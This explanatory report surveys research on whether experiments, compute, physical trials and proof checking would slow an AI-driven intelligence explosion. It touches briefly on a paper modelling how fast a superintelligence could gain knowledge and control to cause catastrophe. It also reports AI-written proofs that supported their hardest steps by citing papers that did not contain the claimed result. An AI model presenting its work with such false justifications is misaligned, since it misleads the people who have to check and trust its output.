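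Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI research. Economists typically estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. AI researchers who think fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

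Economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI would provide smarter and faster ones too. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median. Their median guess was six times. Better researchers might choose more promising experiments, design them to answer several questions at once and stop them as soon as the result was clear. They could also make the software that runs the experiments more efficient.

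Compute matters to research mainly because it runs experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the shortage would ease as AI improved. A sceptic can reply that researchers need near-frontier experiments, which take more compute as frontier models grow. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

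Forethought guesses that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. It expects compute to have little effect early in an explosion and perhaps a large effect later. By the table's figures, though, those two values already give results that differ threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold. Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, defining one as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute in under a year, without new hardware.

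The arguments about smarter researchers and more efficient experiments give good reason to distrust a figure from manufacturing, but they don't provide one for AI research. Forethought's confidence that the ceiling is above 10 comes mostly from thinking through possible savings and talking to researchers. A lot also depends on whether small experiments reveal the improvements that matter for large models.

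### Improvements that appear only at large scale

An algorithm is scale-dependent if its advantage over older methods grows with the computation used in the training run. James Tillman's notes on the subject for Forethought draw on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the network design it replaced.

| Computation in the training run | How many times more the LSTM needs for the same result |
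|---|---|
| About 10¹⁵ operations | 6 |
| About 10¹⁷ operations | 28 |
| The level at which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 | 91 (extrapolated) |

Other improvements are harder to see in a small trial. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a better rule for balancing the size of a model against the amount of training text. The new rule and the old one do about equally well at 10²⁰ operations, so a team that compared them only at that scale would have seen no reason to switch, but for the largest models the new rule cuts the computation needed by a factor of ten or more.

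Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the scales companies used, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155 times, or a doubling about every 13 months, with most of it coming from the Transformer. Chan and colleagues conclude that if compute were fixed or grew slowly, the returns to research would be lower than past data suggest.

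This also weakens Forethought's argument that progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may have come from using a few changes whose benefits grow with scale in ever larger training runs, without many new discoveries. If so, discovery could have slowed while measured efficiency kept rising.

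People disagree about how much compute it takes to find such improvements. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by a team from the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A LessWrong reader replied that researchers had first developed the three largest of those advances at tiny scale. The reader accepted that the versions in modern models probably came partly from larger experiments, but thought researchers might also have found them by extrapolating carefully from small ones.

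Even a tiny trial would have revealed the Transformer's sixfold advantage, and researchers could have seen it growing by testing at several sizes. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from November, Tillman and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss what it means for automated researchers with little compute that an idea's advantage can depend on scale. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that a thousand people had used, each would have on average a thousandth as much compute as each person had. On the trend in the table, using a thousandth of the compute makes the Transformer's advantage about ten times smaller. A 60-fold advantage would shrink to sixfold, which is still easy to detect, but a twofold advantage could vanish or reverse. The AI researchers could pool their compute for larger trials, but then most of them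 would have to wait their turn.

Even if researchers find the right algorithm, they may lack the compute to benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company has more compute. They also give a reason to doubt that the future would look like this. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because compute was growing and those were the ones worth finding. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more from small runs.

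Tillman adds, in notes for Forethought, that scale-dependence makes the past a less reliable guide in both directions. A future company with far more compute might find many improvements that nobody could have noticed before. This matters for an explosion that starts after compute has grown further, but it doesn't help a company whose compute is fixed at a level researchers have already explored.

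### Several bottlenecks at once

Cunningham and colleagues consider several things besides experiments that AI research could run short of: human labour, data, training compute and the compute that runs the AI researchers. In their model, the strength of the feedback loop between AI capability and better algorithms is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link can stop acceleration even if the others are strong.

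Once they allow for ideas getting harder to find, progress accelerates by itself only if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and on that scale the third term is about 6.5. The second term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least about 15%. They calculate an actual figure of around 9% from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, and they think even this is probably too high. They also expect the figure to rise as AI improves. A shortage of experiments would lower it, because more capable researchers would add less to progress if the number of experiments were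 fixed.

A METR test suggests that AI agents could run short of ideas first. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, on a budget that covered both their own thinking and their experiments. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. Spending more on experiments evidently didn't help the agents much. The result comes from a single run on a small model, where experiments are cheap, so it may understate how much compute matters for frontier models. The agents also date from mid-2026, and better ones might not run out of ideas so soon.

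In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating AI researchers as interchangeable units of labour. The standard growth model does this, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks and distinguishes progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

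A software intelligence explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at some tasks while people remain the bottleneck on the rest. Capability gains alone let AI do more tasks, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour across them.

Tadepalli measures each kind of progress by its returns, which have to exceed 1. For efficiency, the calculation is

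returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

with both growth rates in logarithmic units per year. For capability, Tadepalli uses the length of task that AI can complete half the time, which doubled about every 131 days from 2023. The returns come out at 3.45, comfortably above the threshold.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges.

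| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability is sufficient | 37% |
| Only efficiency is sufficient | 7% |
| Neither is sufficient | 7% |

Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning everything else together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not a probability, because the data are too weak and come from past AI development.

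The model also leaves out experimental compute. Its chips run AI researchers, who never wait for an experiment or compete for hardware. Tadepalli does consider a growth rate of 1.15 for research input that includes experiments. Using this rate instead of 0.86 lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80, which is too low for an explosion. On the other hand, the model represents AI that surpasses the best people at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency on that task. Such an AI might need far fewer experiments.

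Scale-dependence also affects Tadepalli's central number, 0.92. Three of the four estimates behind it lie between 0.92 and 1.17. The fourth, which counts only gains that don't depend on scale, is 0.09. If that were the right figure for a company with a fixed stock of chips, the efficiency returns would be only about 0.1, and an explosion could not happen. The figure is probably too low, because an improvement that grows with scale still gives some benefit at a fixed scale.

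### How many experiments, and how long each takes

All these calculations treat compute as throughput, the number of experiments that a company's chips can complete in a given time. Only latency, the time one experiment takes from start to finish, adds serial time, because running more experiments at once doesn't make any one of them finish sooner.

Suppose a company can run 1,000 experiments at once, each takes three days, and a discovery depends on 100 experiments in sequence.

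| Change | Experiments finished per day | Time for one | Time for 100 in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | 3 days | 300 days |
| Twice as many chips, running twice as many experiments | 667 | 3 days | 300 days |
| Experiments need a tenth of the compute, and each uses a tenth of the chips | 3,333 | 3 days | 300 days |
| Experiments need a tenth of the compute, and each uses as many chips as before | 3,333 | 7 hours | 30 days |
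| Better choices halve the number needed in sequence | 333 | 3 days | 150 days (for 50) |

The third and fourth rows use the same compute and complete the same number of experiments, but the discovery takes ten months in the third row and one month in the fourth. A company can therefore use more efficient algorithms to shorten experiments as well as to run more of them. This is why Eth and Davidson expect experiments to get progressively faster during an intelligence explosion. As with training runs, the fourth row holds only if all the chips can stay busy on the smaller job.

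In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models neglect the limits on doing research in parallel. In those growth models, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any period, however short. But no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An AI company couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion models to try.

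Trammell adds a variable for "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as accurate simulators and better ways to coordinate AI agents. If this technology improves as quickly as the research workforce grows, the usual forecast of an explosion holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

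That last case is the middle claim, and past growth rates can't rule it out. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of people and equipment, so the limit on how many researchers could work in parallel rarely mattered. Because AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, Trammell thinks automation could bring a large one-time increase in that limit, but the number of AI researchers could eventually exceed even the higher limit.

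Latency supports the weak claim. Whether it also supports the middle claim depends on how far AI can shorten experiments or reduce the number that must happen in sequence, and nobody has measured either. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT's training, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. If a thousand agents with ample compute got little further in a week than a hundred, duplicated work or the wait for results would be limiting their progress. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would help show which.

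## How far can intelligence shorten experiments in the physical world?

An AI company can sometimes finish an experiment sooner by using more chips, but a drug company testing a lung treatment has to wait for patients to heal, however many doctors it hires. In much of physical science, an AI would have to save time mainly by choosing better experiments. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models how much that could achieve.

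In the model, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. Its selection skill, s, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and the pick turns out to be good with probability q, the share of good hypotheses in the pool. Each test therefore succeeds with probability s + (1 − s)q. Every test takes the same time however clever the agent is, so an agent with skill s₁ makes discoveries faster than an agent with skill s₂ by a factor of

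speed-up = [s₁ + (1 − s₁)q] / [s₂ + (1 − s₂)q]

If s₁ is 0.9, s₂ is 0.1 and a tenth of the hypotheses are good, the more skilled agent succeeds in 91% of its tests and the less skilled one in 19%. The speed-up is therefore 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8.

| Share of good hypotheses | Tests per success with skill 0.9 | Tests per success with skill 0.1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
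| 10% | 1.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Close to zero | 1.1 | 10 | 9 |

The speed-up never exceeds s₁/s₂, which is 9 here. Skill saves little time when good hypotheses are common, because random guesses often work. If good hypotheses are rare, skill avoids many wasted tests, but the agent still has to test the right hypothesis.

### What the simulations found

Luuk also simulated agents searching among 100 possible discoveries. Some discoveries are prerequisites for others, and the value of each depends on which others the agent has already made. Most scenarios add many useless hypotheses. In two scenarios, the agent needs slow authorisations before it can test ten of the most important hypotheses. A run ends when the agent has no more useful hypotheses to test. The table shows average times over 100 runs.

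| Scenario | Time per test | Skill 0.1 | Skill 0.9 | Perfect skill | Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% already known, no useless hypotheses added | 1 | 22 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| 70% already known, many useless hypotheses | 1 | 98 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% already known | 1 | 90 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisations | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
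| Physical, 10% already known | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisations | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even an agent that always chooses perfectly needs 902 units of time in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Most of this gap comes from Luuk's assumption that a physical test takes 100 units, because the perfect agent spends the equivalent of about nine tests in each scenario. Nine tests in a row would take nine days if each took a day, or nine years if each took a year, and the simulation can't show which is closer to real science.

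The first two rows illustrate what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. Adding useless hypotheses raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, but only because the less skilled agent wastes far more time. The skilled agent's time rises slightly, from 12.2 to 13.1. So progress can be slow even when the speed-up over human scientists is large. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff to rely on new physical technology has to explain how the necessary tests could be quick.

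Authorisations slow the skilled agent most. In the digital scenario, they make the agent with skill 0.9 take 4.9 times as long, compared with 1.6 times for the agent with skill 0.1. The skilled agent wastes so little time on bad hypotheses that it spends most of its time waiting for permission. By the same logic, slow human institutions would delay a superintelligence proportionally more than people.

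### Where the ceiling comes from

Luuk's ceiling follows from assuming that skill can't exceed 1 and that every test takes a fixed time, and it depends on the weaker agent's skill. An agent with a skill of 0.1 needs about ten tests on average to find a good hypothesis, even if only one in a billion is good. That skill seems high for human scientists in a field like drug discovery, where Luuk cites an estimate of about 10³³ potentially interesting molecules. If people needed 1,000 tests for each success, then by the same formula an agent with a skill of 1 could work 1,000 times faster. The ratio s₁/s₂ can't give a real limit until somebody measures the skill of real scientists.

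The limit on the number of tests is firmer, because in this model even perfect test selection requires one test for each discovery.

Luuk argues that the chain of prerequisites is a small-scale version of recursive self-improvement, since some discoveries give the agent access to many more. This is the least convincing part of the model, because nothing the agent discovers helps it choose better hypotheses or makes later tests shorter. That feedback drives acceleration in the growth models, and progress can't keep accelerating without it. The simulations therefore can't support the strong claim that digestion stops acceleration altogether. They support the middle claim that slow steps cap the speed-up from more intelligence, but only for work in which the number of tests and the time they take are fixed.

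### Ways round a slow test

Luuk's agents run one test at a time. With enough laboratories, an agent could test every available hypothesis at once, and the minimum time would depend on the longest chain of discoveries in which each requires the one before it, rather than on the total number of discoveries. Luuk replies that parallel tests produce more results without making any of them arrive sooner, and that they require equipment and permission. Both points are correct, but parallel testing still saves a lot of time when the discoveries don't depend on each other.

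A smarter agent could also design tests that answer several questions. For example, a baker might want to know whether to change the amounts of yeast, salt and water. Baking eight loaves on the same night, one for each combination of old and new amounts, would reveal the effect of each change and how the changes interact. In Luuk's model, confirming three improvements takes three tests, so even a perfect chooser would need three nights. Luuk accepts that real experiments can be more informative than a yes or no, but argues that the gain would be small because the perfect chooser already runs close to the minimum number of tests. That argument is too quick, because the minimum itself falls when one round of tests can settle more than one hypothesis, as the baker's eight loaves do.

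The tests may get shorter too. Luuk calls the fixed test time "the model's strongest structural commitment" and concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster. If developing an instrument takes two tests of 100 units each, and every later test then takes 10 units, nine discoveries take 290 units, including the development time, instead of 900.

Simulations and existing data can replace some physical experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that laboratory methods would have taken 80 years to produce the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted in one year. They expect simulations to replace many experiments in fields such as biochemistry and materials science, and they expect AI to find a great deal in existing data. They argue that when experiments are scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions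 of years of human thought to designing the most useful ones.

Scientists still have to confirm the results in the physical world. Luuk gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012. For most of that time, they were waiting for a machine that could find it, not for a better theory. DeBardeleben (2026) similarly argues in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that scientists can trust simulations only where measurements have shown them to be accurate.

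DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes an imaginary search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow them to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make but has enough instrument time to measure only two. Agents that thought a thousand times faster might propose ten million compositions, but the laboratory would still measure only two. Better simulations would help by making those two more likely to work.

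Automated laboratories can increase the capacity of the last step. In a closed-loop laboratory, AI agents propose an experiment, run it on the instruments, analyse the result and choose the next one. DeBardeleben expects these laboratories to help most where samples and procedures are standard, and less in fields that depend on unique observations, field expeditions or very large facilities.

Thinking without new evidence may also stop producing useful new ideas. DeBardeleben cites an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system built a network of scientific concepts over up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the system further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections among them. This was only one system, but the result suggests that an experiment becomes more useful than another round of thought once new concepts stop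 leading further away.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress could happen within a decade of AI matching human researchers. Overall progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow ones elsewhere. They expect smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

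Their conservative forecast is that research effort grows about ten-million-fold in that decade. In a footnote, they consider what would happen if researchers did the easily divided work first, so that progress increasingly had to wait for experiments done in sequence. In this model, multiplying research effort by m makes progress faster by a factor of

1 + 0.75 × ln m

A thousand times the effort makes progress about 6 times faster, and ten million times the effort makes it about 13 times faster. The larger speedup would be just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. But the formula doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case is no longer clear once they include this.

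To allow for shortages of physical labour and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage. Luuk assumes a limit to how much extra thinking can help, while they assume there isn't one, so neither formula is evidence of whether real laboratories have such a limit. Even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, a tenfold speed-up is slow by the standards of a fast takeoff, because a technology that would otherwise take 20 years to develop would still take two.

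### A drug designed in 18 months

Drug development shows more clearly which steps AI can already shorten. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. AI systems identified a protein that contributes to the scarring and designed a molecule to block it. Going from finding the protein to choosing a drug candidate for further development took about 18 months, according to the company's paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of AI in drug discovery, puts the usual time for this stage at three to five years.

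Next, a phase I trial checked the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the phase IIa trial, in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for up to 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after a full breath than before treatment, above the roughly 80 millilitres that doctors consider important. But each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, so the company needed a larger trial.

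*Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, another review, dates the phase IIa success to 2024. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first phase III patient. Even if the phase IIa result came at the end of 2024, the company took about 20 months to go from that result to the first phase III dose, longer than AI and human researchers took to find the target and design the drug.

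Speeding up drug design with AI has only a small effect on total development time. Drug development can take up to 15 years (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). In a 15-year project, cutting a three-to-five-year design stage to 18 months saves 1.5 to 3.5 years. Even if AI did the design instantly, the project would still take 10 to 12 years, so by Amdahl's law the speed-up could be at most 1.5 times.

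That calculation leaves out any improvement in the choice of drug. Most candidates fail, and a company that picks better ones has to start over less often. The evidence that AI helps companies pick better ones is mixed so far. Bilodeau reports that AI-developed drugs have succeeded more often than others in phase I, but that the advantage may not last into later trials. Verge Genomics' AI-identified treatment for the nerve disease ALS failed to get past an early trial. Even with better choices, a successful project would take about as long as it does now, because the right drug has to go through the same trials.

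Some of the delay between trials has little to do with biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its phase III results. One possible reason was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. This delay is part of human digestion, and a government could shorten it without any advance in AI. But nobody can find out in a week whether a drug is still safe after a year of treatment, unless some quicker measurement reliably predicts the answer. A superintelligence might help a lot in finding such a measurement, though someone would have to check the measurement's predictions against patients treated for a year.

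### Practice that only the world can provide

Reed extends the argument from testing answers to finding problems. An AI gets good at what it practises, and Reed thinks real problems come only from slow, serial contact with the world. The AI company Mechanize, for example, says it has an engineer spend a week building each practice environment to correct one failure observed in a leading model. Reed doubts that this kind of work could continue inside a data centre all the way to superintelligence.

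Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have to spend tens of billions of hours writing examples from scratch to teach AI to program. Reed believes that most occupations lack ready-made examples now. For instance, Reed is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. An AI could help to design one, but it would need advice from soldiers and would have to see its first prototypes crash.

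Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours to play. Reed prepares for weeks before each game, reading strategy advice and planning every round, but finds the plan almost useless within minutes because the other players do unexpected things. Reed thinks an AI that had spent a year improving itself in a data centre would likewise find its plans almost useless soon after it came out.

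The example is not very persuasive, because Reed plays rarely, whereas thousands of copies of an AI could play thousands of games at once and share what they learned. The same is true of many jobs. A shop's Christmas season comes once a year, but an AI working in 10,000 shops could learn from 10,000 seasons at the same time. Wider deployment can't make the next season come sooner, though, and an AI that needs to see how customers respond over several months before trying something else would still have to wait. Reed's argument is therefore strongest for skills that depend on a long sequence of slow feedback. For skills with quick feedback, the main obstacle is getting permission to practise in enough places.

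A reader of Reed's essay replied that models' ability to generalise may improve suddenly after enough training. AI companies could then deploy their models in a few industries where data are cheap and apply what the models learn to other industries. Reed already exempts programming from the argument, since AI companies are their own customers for it. It is unclear whether the skills would carry over to other occupations, as it is for skills learned from virtual tasks.

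*Limits to Learning*, a forum post, draws a similar conclusion from human history. It relies on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which attributes human success mainly to knowledge that people accumulate over generations and copy from each other. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they didn't know, as the Inuit did, how to build igloos, hunt local animals and make suitable clothing. The Romans never replaced their clumsy numerals with the Hindu-Arabic system, though they were presumably no less intelligent than the people who use it now. Luuk similarly argues that Archimedes couldn't have discovered relativity without algebra, calculus and experiments that came some two thousand years later.

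The post concludes that an AI that has absorbed everything people know will have to make further progress as people do, by trying things that mostly fail. It makes an exception for the game of Go, which a program mastered within days by playing against itself. To show how much more knowledge matters than intelligence, it asks whether readers would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper from the next 50 years.

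Most scientists would probably take the papers. But the question assumes the papers already exist, and the dispute is about how quickly an AI could write them. The post also goes too far when it says chimpanzees and humans differ little or not at all in individual intelligence. As a commenter objected, some people learn much faster than others from the same material and do more with it.

Human culture may also have accumulated slowly because each generation has to relearn the basics, which copies of an AI don't have to do. The post accepts that AI agents are easy to duplicate and warns that a large group of them could develop a culture of their own. History is good evidence that new knowledge requires trial and error, but much weaker evidence of how long each trial has to take.

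### Does superintelligence need these experiments?

Luuk assumes an AI that is already superintelligent and asks how quickly it could gain the knowledge and control to cause a catastrophe. Here, as in the forum post on superknowledge, the slow experiments come after superintelligence arrives, so they delay its arrival only if building it requires the same experiments.

A software intelligence explosion would mostly need experiments on AI systems, which run on computers. Luuk therefore exempts purely digital work from the argument, except where the tests are slow or people have to authorise the next step. The exception for slow tests matters because pretraining a frontier model takes about three months, roughly as long as patients took the drug in rentosertib's phase IIa trial. However, better algorithms can shorten a training run, and developers can learn a lot from smaller models in the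 meantime. Researchers testing a lung drug have no small version of a patient's lungs that heals much faster.

Under the broader meaning of superintelligence, which covers every field, an AI wouldn't have to cure a disease to qualify, because it could be better than any biologist at designing experiments before it had run any. But it might need practice in the physical world to become that good in every field. Physical delays could then hold back the last and broadest part of takeoff while software progress continued quickly. How long they would last depends on how much practice each field requires, which nobody has measured.

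Delays are much harder to avoid when using a superintelligence than when building one. Even if it picked the right lung drug at once, it would have to wait 12 weeks for the results of a trial like rentosertib's, and approval would probably take years under present rules.

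## What happens when proofs arrive faster than they can be checked and understood?

Mathematics doesn't require clinical trials or collider experiments, so any delay after an AI finds a proof comes from digesting it. In 2026, AI systems found proofs so quickly that digestion began to fall behind.

### Five stages from proof to textbook

The mathematician Terence Tao describes where he expects the work to pile up. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a public lecture he gave in July, starts from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. He then amends it whenever it would lead to a bad result. Solving problems as fast as possible produces many wrong solutions, for example, so somebody has to check them. He ends up with five stages:

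1. Generation: somebody finds a proof.
2. Verification: a person or a computer confirms that it is correct.
3. Exposition: somebody writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. Publication: referees accept it, and other mathematicians absorb it and use it in their own work.
5. Canonicalisation: mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one and put it in the textbooks.

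Tao says AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages, and he expects a queue to form in front of every stage after the first. He calls this "proof indigestion". He considers canonicalisation the most valuable stage, but the slowest and the hardest to speed up with AI, because it requires broad agreement among mathematicians.

Suppose AI systems find 100 proofs a month and computers check them all, but mathematicians can write up only 20 a month and journals can publish only 10. After a year there are 960 correct proofs that nobody has explained, 120 papers waiting for referees and 120 published papers. Finding proofs ten times faster would add to the unexplained proofs without increasing the number published. But these backlogs wouldn't slow the search for proofs unless the AI needed the published versions to find the next ones. Whether mathematics supports the sceptics' argument about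 superintelligence depends mostly on whether the AI needs them.

### What ten problems cost to grade

The *First Proof* project tests AI on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected ten problems from different fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages, and gave four AI systems 24 hours to solve all ten without help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call publicly available models many times and combine the answers.

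Across the four systems, seven of the ten problems received a passing grade, meaning referees judged at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. The harness described in *ProofCouncil* (2026) solved six, at about $350 per problem. Single queries to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12 each and solved four of the nine problems in that comparison. On one problem, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

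Grading was slower. Thirty experts met at Harvard for two days to referee 39 solutions, none longer than 12 pages. If everyone was there for both days, that is about 60 days of expert work, or a day and a half per solution. The referees often found meticulous detail on routine steps but little on the hardest one, which was sometimes justified by citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. Tao explains that this makes checking harder because the level of detail doesn't show readers where to slow down. When people write proofs, they usually leave signs of which steps they found difficult, such as an unusually careful lemma.

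A third batch of ten new problems followed in October. ProofCouncil solved nine this time and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Each submission still needed two or three human referees.

### Checking by machine

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and proofs. Translating a proof into such a language is called formalisation, and until recently it took so much skilled labour that few people did it.

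On 21 June, Tao reported that this had changed within weeks. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) describes his post about a project to put the numerical estimates of number theory into Lean. Volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had taken weeks to finish a task, but AI was now finishing almost every task within hours. But its proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones and contained redundant code. Reading and organising them had become the bottleneck.

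Much larger formalisations followed. In August, Anthropic reported that its Claude model had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after working largely autonomously for 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long.

The most extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Williams (2026) says in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians used several separate checkers to confirm that the proof is correct.

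Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone reading 50 pages every working day would need about 20 years to finish. Verifying the proof took one day, but the work of explaining it had hardly begun.

Machine checking leaves some work for people. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about any AI-written proof in Lean:

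- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians think it means?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean?

Computers can answer the last three. The first needs human judgement, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so nobody had to rely on a new definition. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, add that checking a proof doesn't show whether the result is new or important.

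A machine-checked proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. Torres describes a paper arguing that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the paper is right, checking the Lean proof didn't show whether the written argument worked.

AI can also help people check ordinary written proofs faster. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, another mathematician posted a colleague's 940-page proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people using AI models had reported problems in the proof.

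### How long does explanation take?

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It states that such a map can be undone by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Claude Fable 5 was working on the problem on 19 July. Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions the next day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it that same day with another proof checker, Isabelle, as described in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

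Anyone patient enough can check the counterexample by hand, but seeing where it came from is much harder. Tao wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* for his blog a day after the announcement. Max Weinreich, whose essay *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) calls for mathematicians to reject AI altogether, points out that by Tao's own account the explanation reports ideas that came from AI. Weinreich thinks this reduces the mathematician to a messenger. For the question of speed, though, it means that AI can help explain proofs as well as find them.

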